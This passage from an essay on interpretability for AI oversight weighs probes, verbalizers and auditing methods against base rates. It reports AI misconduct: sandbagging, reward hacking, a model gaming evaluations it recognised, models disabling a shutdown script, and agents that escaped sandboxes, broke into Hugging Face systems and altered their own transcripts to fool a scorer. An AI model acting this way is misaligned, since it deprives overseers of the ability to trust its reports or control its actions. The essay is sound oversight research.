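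The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in these descriptions and steered the model as in the rabbit experiment, at a single token at the end of the formula. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it probably did more than promote a particular word.

Šekrst and Geld point out that the altered state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the task's instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs. On Chalmers's thin notion of belief, the first two are hard to separate, because a state that represents even numbers as rewarded and guides the choice accordingly does most of what a belief would do. A mere disposition to give even numbers is a more serious alternative. One could rule it out by applying the same vector to a task where avoiding the penalty requires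 a different kind of answer. The experiment also shows only what the model takes the reward to be, not whether it wants the reward for itself or treats the formula as another instruction to follow.

### Recovering a list of instructions

Instructions are closer to a model's aims than truth or topic are, and they are easier to check than intentions because the prompt contains them. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer to recover all the instructions behind a response from the hidden states that produced it. For example, a user might ask for an email to their boss that is polite, mentions the date of a meeting and doesn't reveal that the meeting is a surprise party.

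PRISM reads the hidden states of the last 128 tokens of the response at one layer. It doesn't receive the prompt, the prompt's hidden states or a question. It uses a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.5-9B, with a small set of added weights, and writes a bulleted list of instructions. Supervised training teaches it the format. In reinforcement learning, another language model then compares each list with the true instructions and awards

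reward = coverage − 0.4 × invented share − length penalty,

where coverage is the share of true instructions that the list includes, and the invented share is the proportion of its items that have no support. If PRISM recovers three of the four instructions for the email and invents one, it scores 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65. Missing an instruction costs more because an overseer can see a false item and check it, but cannot see a missing one.

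PRISM's average reward was 0.754, compared with 0.532 for the best earlier method. Since the other terms can only lower the reward, PRISM must have covered at least 75% of the instructions on average. The tests included hidden objectives, such as steering users towards a product, and instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. The earlier methods were not trained to produce lists of instructions, which probably explains part of the gap.

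The result is encouraging because the lists have to include prohibitions as well as subjects, so "do not reveal the party" and "reveal the party" would be different items. However, a reader can infer several of the instructions from a polite email that mentions a date, so a fair baseline would be the score of a model given only the last 128 tokens of text. The prohibition is the most informative item because an email can follow it without mentioning the party at all.

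Even a complete list would contain the instructions the model received, not necessarily those it adopted. Gressel and colleagues built the correct lists from the prompts, and they call their work a first step towards finding the instructions that actually steer the response. For their security tests, they chose attacks that the model did not refuse, so the model would often have acted on the instructions it read. Researchers could separate reading an instruction from acting on it by testing PRISM on documents whose hidden instructions the model sometimes follows and sometimes ignores. If PRISM listed an instruction equally often in both cases, it would be detecting what the model had been told to do rather than what it was trying to do.

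## Does oversight need the specific proposition?

The difficulty of reading claims and attitudes from hidden states suggests an argument against relying on them for oversight:

1. To oversee a model's intentions, we have to know what it believes and what it aims at.
2. Knowing this requires specific propositions, together with the model's attitudes to them.
3. Present methods of reading hidden states recover these unreliably.
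4. Present methods therefore cannot support the oversight of intentions.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that unreliable readings are no help. They can help an overseer who checks them against other evidence.

### Judging intentions by behaviour

An overseer might be able to rely on what a model does without knowing what it believes. For example, a monitor can stop an agent from deleting a database without knowing why the agent tried. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well one can tell, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. But AISI also wants monitoring to catch systems that pursue an unsanctioned strategy, and a single action is rarely enough to tell a strategy from a mistake.

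Overseers can sometimes learn what they need by observing more of a model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a test in which a model solves mathematics problems on a computer that is due to shut down before it finishes. The model can prevent this by disabling a script, and models sometimes did so even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The researchers learned how the model ranked its instructions without reading any hidden states.

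Jacob Steinhardt, who helped develop LatentQA and propositional probes, sets out a plan by the research organisation Transluce in *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026). Transluce would train an assistant to turn questions about a model into tests of this kind, written as short programs. The plan's working hypothesis is that such programs can express any well-defined oversight question.

In Steinhardt's example, the assistant investigates when a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. It looks for kinds of task on which the model does worse when the task is labelled "[SAFETY EVAL]". To test one kind, the program generates 20 tasks and has the model do each with and without the label. Another model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports a gap if replies to the labelled tasks score more than 1.5 points lower on average.

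The answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the program again. They would have to, since a search through many kinds of task will turn up gaps by chance. If the ratings vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two averages of 20 has a standard error of

√(2²/20 + 2²/20) ≈ 0.63.

A gap above 1.5 would then occur by chance about 0.9% of the time, or nine times in a search through 1,000 kinds of task.

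A more serious problem is that the model may recognise both versions as tests. Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising evaluations and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its hidden states, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate may differ, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and could have disturbed the model in other ways. But the 0% was clearly misleading, and the researchers needed to know something about the model's beliefs to see why.

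Steinhardt's programs can also read and change hidden states, so his approach could include this experiment. It requires a test for every claim about a model, whether or not the evidence comes from inside the model. The first premise therefore still holds, but hidden states are only one source of evidence about what a model believes and wants.

### When a theme is enough

The direction that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5's hidden states doesn't express a complete proposition, yet it was enough to show that the tests could not be trusted. This is evidence against the second premise, and a case from Claude Opus 4.6's training is clearer evidence.

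Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached the word "vodka". When they changed the word to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

They then searched the descriptions from five transcripts for language names. The replies in these transcripts switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model began to write in it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared.

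The researchers suspected that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. A model could learn from such examples to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

A count of the word "Russian" cannot show whether the model believed the user was Russian or was preparing to write in Russian. Either possibility was a good reason to search the training data for foreign-language replies to English prompts. The researchers found such replies, which supported the explanation without their having to read more hidden states. An overseer needs to distinguish two interpretations only if they call for different actions. The full descriptions did suggest that the model took the user for a non-native speaker, which probably helped the researchers guess what was wrong. If the guess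 had been mistaken, they would have lost only the time spent searching.

Probes for reward hacking also rely on a coarse signal. Reward hacking means earning a reward through a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as copying the answer key. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports it in 50–96% of runs across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks. Its examples include copying solutions from memory, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, so a broad definition may account for some of these high rates.

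The researchers found a direction associated with hacking by comparing average hidden states on simple, artificial code examples, then built probes to detect it. They report that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when reading the agent's chain of thought. If so, the hidden states contain a usable signal that the written reasoning lacks.

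Goodfire's researchers checked what the direction represents by finding the internet texts that activated it most. One was about manufacturers designing computers to run fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-processing model that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These texts are good evidence that the direction is connected with gaming a measure. However, a model reading about rigged speed tests is not cheating, so the direction responds at least partly to cheating as a topic, just as many deception probes respond to deception as a topic. The claim that models "know" they are hacking therefore needs more evidence.

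For some purposes, it matters little whether a probe detects a topic or a specific proposition. Goodfire suggests using the probes to find broken training environments and impossible tasks, which encourage models to cheat. Suppose a probe flags 95% of hacked runs and 1% of honest ones, and developers run a model 100 times in each environment. If the model hacks 30% of the time in one environment, the probe will flag about 29 runs there, compared with about one in an environment without hacking. The developers can then fix the environment without knowing what the model intended in any particular run.

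### Searching for rare cases

A probe with the same error rates would be much less useful for finding rare misbehaviour. Suppose that 100 transcripts in a million contain it. The probe detects 95 of them, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alerts. Only

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

of the alerts are real. More generally, if a share π of transcripts contains misbehaviour, and the probe has a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are real is

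πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table shows how much this depends on π when d is 95% and f is 1%.

| Transcripts with misbehaviour | Real alerts per million | False alerts per million | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

At the lowest rate, half of the alerts would be real only if the probe flagged no more than about one honest transcript in 10,500. Showing that a probe is this accurate would also be hard. If a probe flags none of n honest transcripts, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, so developers would need to test around 32,000 honest transcripts with no false alarms.

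The volume can be far larger than a million. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 4.8 million false alerts. At five minutes each, checking them would take 400,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 200 people.

The probe is still useful for screening. In the example with a million transcripts, it reduces the number that need further checks to about 10,000 and misses only five real cases. Less accurate detectors may also be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested single neurons in open models as detectors of harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but generally better than keyword or similarity search. Because they need no extra training or labels, they might help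 detect a new kind of misbehaviour before anyone has collected examples of it.

A second stage then has to sort the alerts. If it passes 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real alerts and 100 false ones remain, so 46% are real. But many of the false alerts will resemble the real cases more than ordinary transcripts do, because they share whatever the probe detects, which may be little more than the topic. A second detector that also relied on the topic might pass half of these false alerts, leaving about 5,000 and raising the share of real ones only to 1.7%.

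Suppose the probe flags a coding agent for cheating. The agent may have copied the answer key, found the key and told the user, fixed a test that made cheating possible, or written a lesson about cheating. To distinguish these cases, the second stage has to establish who did what, whether the user allowed it, and whether the agent disclosed it. These are specific propositions with participants, roles and negations, so the second premise holds for this stage.

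Most of these propositions are in the transcript, though, along with the agent's commands, the files it opened and the user's instructions. A language model or a person can read them there much more reliably than from hidden states. In the remaining cases, the transcript fits both an honest mistake and an attempt to mislead. For example, an agent might report that all tests passed after running a command that silently skipped some of them. It lied only if it knew about the skipped tests, and the transcript may not show whether it did.

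Hidden states could add the most in such cases, but these cases also require precision that verbalizers lack. In Denamganaï's experiments, autoencoder descriptions did little to help readers tell a true account of a conversation from similar false ones.

The compute required is a further obstacle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, which makes it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing every token of 10,000 transcripts of that length would take about 50 billion tokens of output. A monitor can sample positions instead, but it may then miss a position that matters.

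Anthropic nevertheless uses tools of this type. Lindsey writes that the company now runs production monitors based on methods for translating hidden states into text, but that these methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is consistent with the third premise, that present methods are unreliable, but not with the conclusion that they cannot support oversight. An extra monitor is worth having if it catches some cases that others miss and its false alerts are easy to check.

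### Finding a hidden motive

The best evidence that an unreliable verbalizer can help an investigation comes from an auditing game, in which an investigator tries to find out what is wrong with a model that researchers have deliberately corrupted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study. This model's training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. They included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to recommending that users see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

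The investigator, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the corrupted model and, depending on the condition, use an autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It had to find the model's underlying motive, which was to exploit known errors in reward models, and list as many of the resulting quirks as it could. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the motive without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that labelled this an instance of "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for particular preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

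The natural language autoencoder mainly helped the agents connect a quirk they had already seen to the general motive. It did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found. Its advantage also depended on their other tools. It gave no benefit when the agents could search the early training data, which included the invented study, and they often found the study almost immediately. When they could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later stages, and the autoencoder did help.

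This success is what one would expect from a method that is better at themes than details. The phrase "reward model biases" names a theme, which the agent could test by asking the model for more recipes. If the description had been false, the agent would have wasted some of its time, but it had other evidence to use.

The result may not carry over to a model with an unknown motive. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the model's midpoint because an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When autoencoders were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, their output often mentioned particular preferences but never the reward-model bias behind them. An investigator who didn't know what to look for could easily have chosen that later layer.

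The verbalizer may also have drawn on information in its own weights. Its training text did not include the invented study, but it started as a copy of the corrupted model, which had already learned about the study. It could therefore have mentioned the study when given a hidden state about chocolate in a recipe, even if that hidden state contained no reference to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the result as evidence that training an autoencoder can draw out such hidden knowledge. This is useful in an audit whether the information came from the hidden state or the verbalizer's weights. The source matters more for a claim that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe.

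Nanda and colleagues consider sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. For a clear question, they recommend building a dataset to answer it and first trying simple methods, such as prompts, probes and reading the chain of thought. Natural language autoencoders also seem to be useful for finding the unexpected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask an activation oracle whether the model represented an English-speaking user as Russian. Even if they had asked, the oracle could have produced a plausible answer from the question alone.

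### How much precision each task needs

Whether the second premise holds depends on what the overseer is trying to do.

| Task | What the overseer must tell apart | Is a theme enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Transcripts worth checking and the rest | Usually, if a more precise check follows |
| Comparing evaluations | Higher and lower rates of some behaviour or belief | Yes, if the method's errors are similar in both |
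| Generating hypotheses | Explanations worth testing and the rest | Often, if tests are cheap |
| Attributing intent after an incident | A plan and a mistake that left the same evidence | Rarely |
| Clearing a model of suspicion | The absence of a harmful aim and a failure to detect it | No |

When researchers compare evaluations, errors in single transcripts matter less than whether the method makes them equally often. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share p of transcripts, and that the method flags a share d of these and a share f of the others. The measured rate is

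m = f + (d − f)p.

If d and f are the same for two evaluations, and d is larger than f, the evaluation with more awareness will have the higher measured rate. But suppose the true rate is 10% in both and d is 50%, while f is 2% for one evaluation and 10% for the other because its questions have a recognisable format. The measured rates are then 6.8% and 14%, and the second evaluation appears to cause about twice as much suspicion. Rewriting the same evaluation, as Anthropic did to make its prompts more realistic, only partly avoids this problem, because rewriting also changes the format.

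Attributing intent is harder because there is usually only one incident, so there is nothing to average over. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. As far as the published reports show, nobody read the model's hidden states. The main model was not available for questioning afterwards.

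People still attributed a fairly specific aim to the agents. Goodfire describes the break-in as reconnaissance to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. OpenAI's report on the breach says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. People can therefore draw quite precise conclusions about intentions from text, at least when models write down what they are planning.

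The same incident shows the danger of relying on text alone. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and researched ways to alter or delete them. METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed better ones. Hidden states might have provided independent evidence, but only if someone had saved them during the original run, because running the model again on an altered transcript would produce the hidden states for the altered text. Saving hidden states seems feasible. At 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, one layer takes about 10 kilobytes per token, or 10 gigabytes for a million tokens.

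Even with the right hidden states, a theme would tell investigators little. Suppose they think a plan and a mistake are equally likely, and that descriptions mention deception in 60% of cases with a plan and 30% of cases with a mistake, since a model may also think of deception when it notices an error. A description that mentions deception then raises the probability of a plan from 50% only to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 67%.

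Each further description from a neighbouring token would add less than this, because these descriptions tend to repeat the same errors. It is better to test for something we would expect from a plan but not from a mistake, as the DeepMind team did when it clarified the shutdown instruction.

That experiment cleared Gemini of one specific suspicion. It is much harder to clear a model of having any harmful aim, because the evidence is then mostly what a method failed to find. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. A method would detect such an aim 60% of the time and raises false alarms for 4% of innocent models. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to

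(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4%.

To bring it down to 0.1%, the method would have to detect hidden aims about 99% of the time. Nobody knows the detection rate for aims that no one has thought of. In the auditing game, the output of the autoencoders trained on the later layer never mentioned reward-model bias, although the model's motive was to exploit that bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that hidden states may contain information that a verbalizer cannot put into words. For example, a model with an implanted backdoor might be unable to say what triggers it.

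A nearly complete account of how a network works could in principle rule out a hidden aim, but the teams at DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from making such an account their main goal. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind think it is still far out of reach and measure their progress by results on specific safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety now or within 18 months. One reader of the DeepMind team's post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, with no use in mind. The team agrees that some researchers should work this way but thinks too many already do. The objection seems strongest when the goal is to show that a model has no harmful aim, since better triage would not show that.
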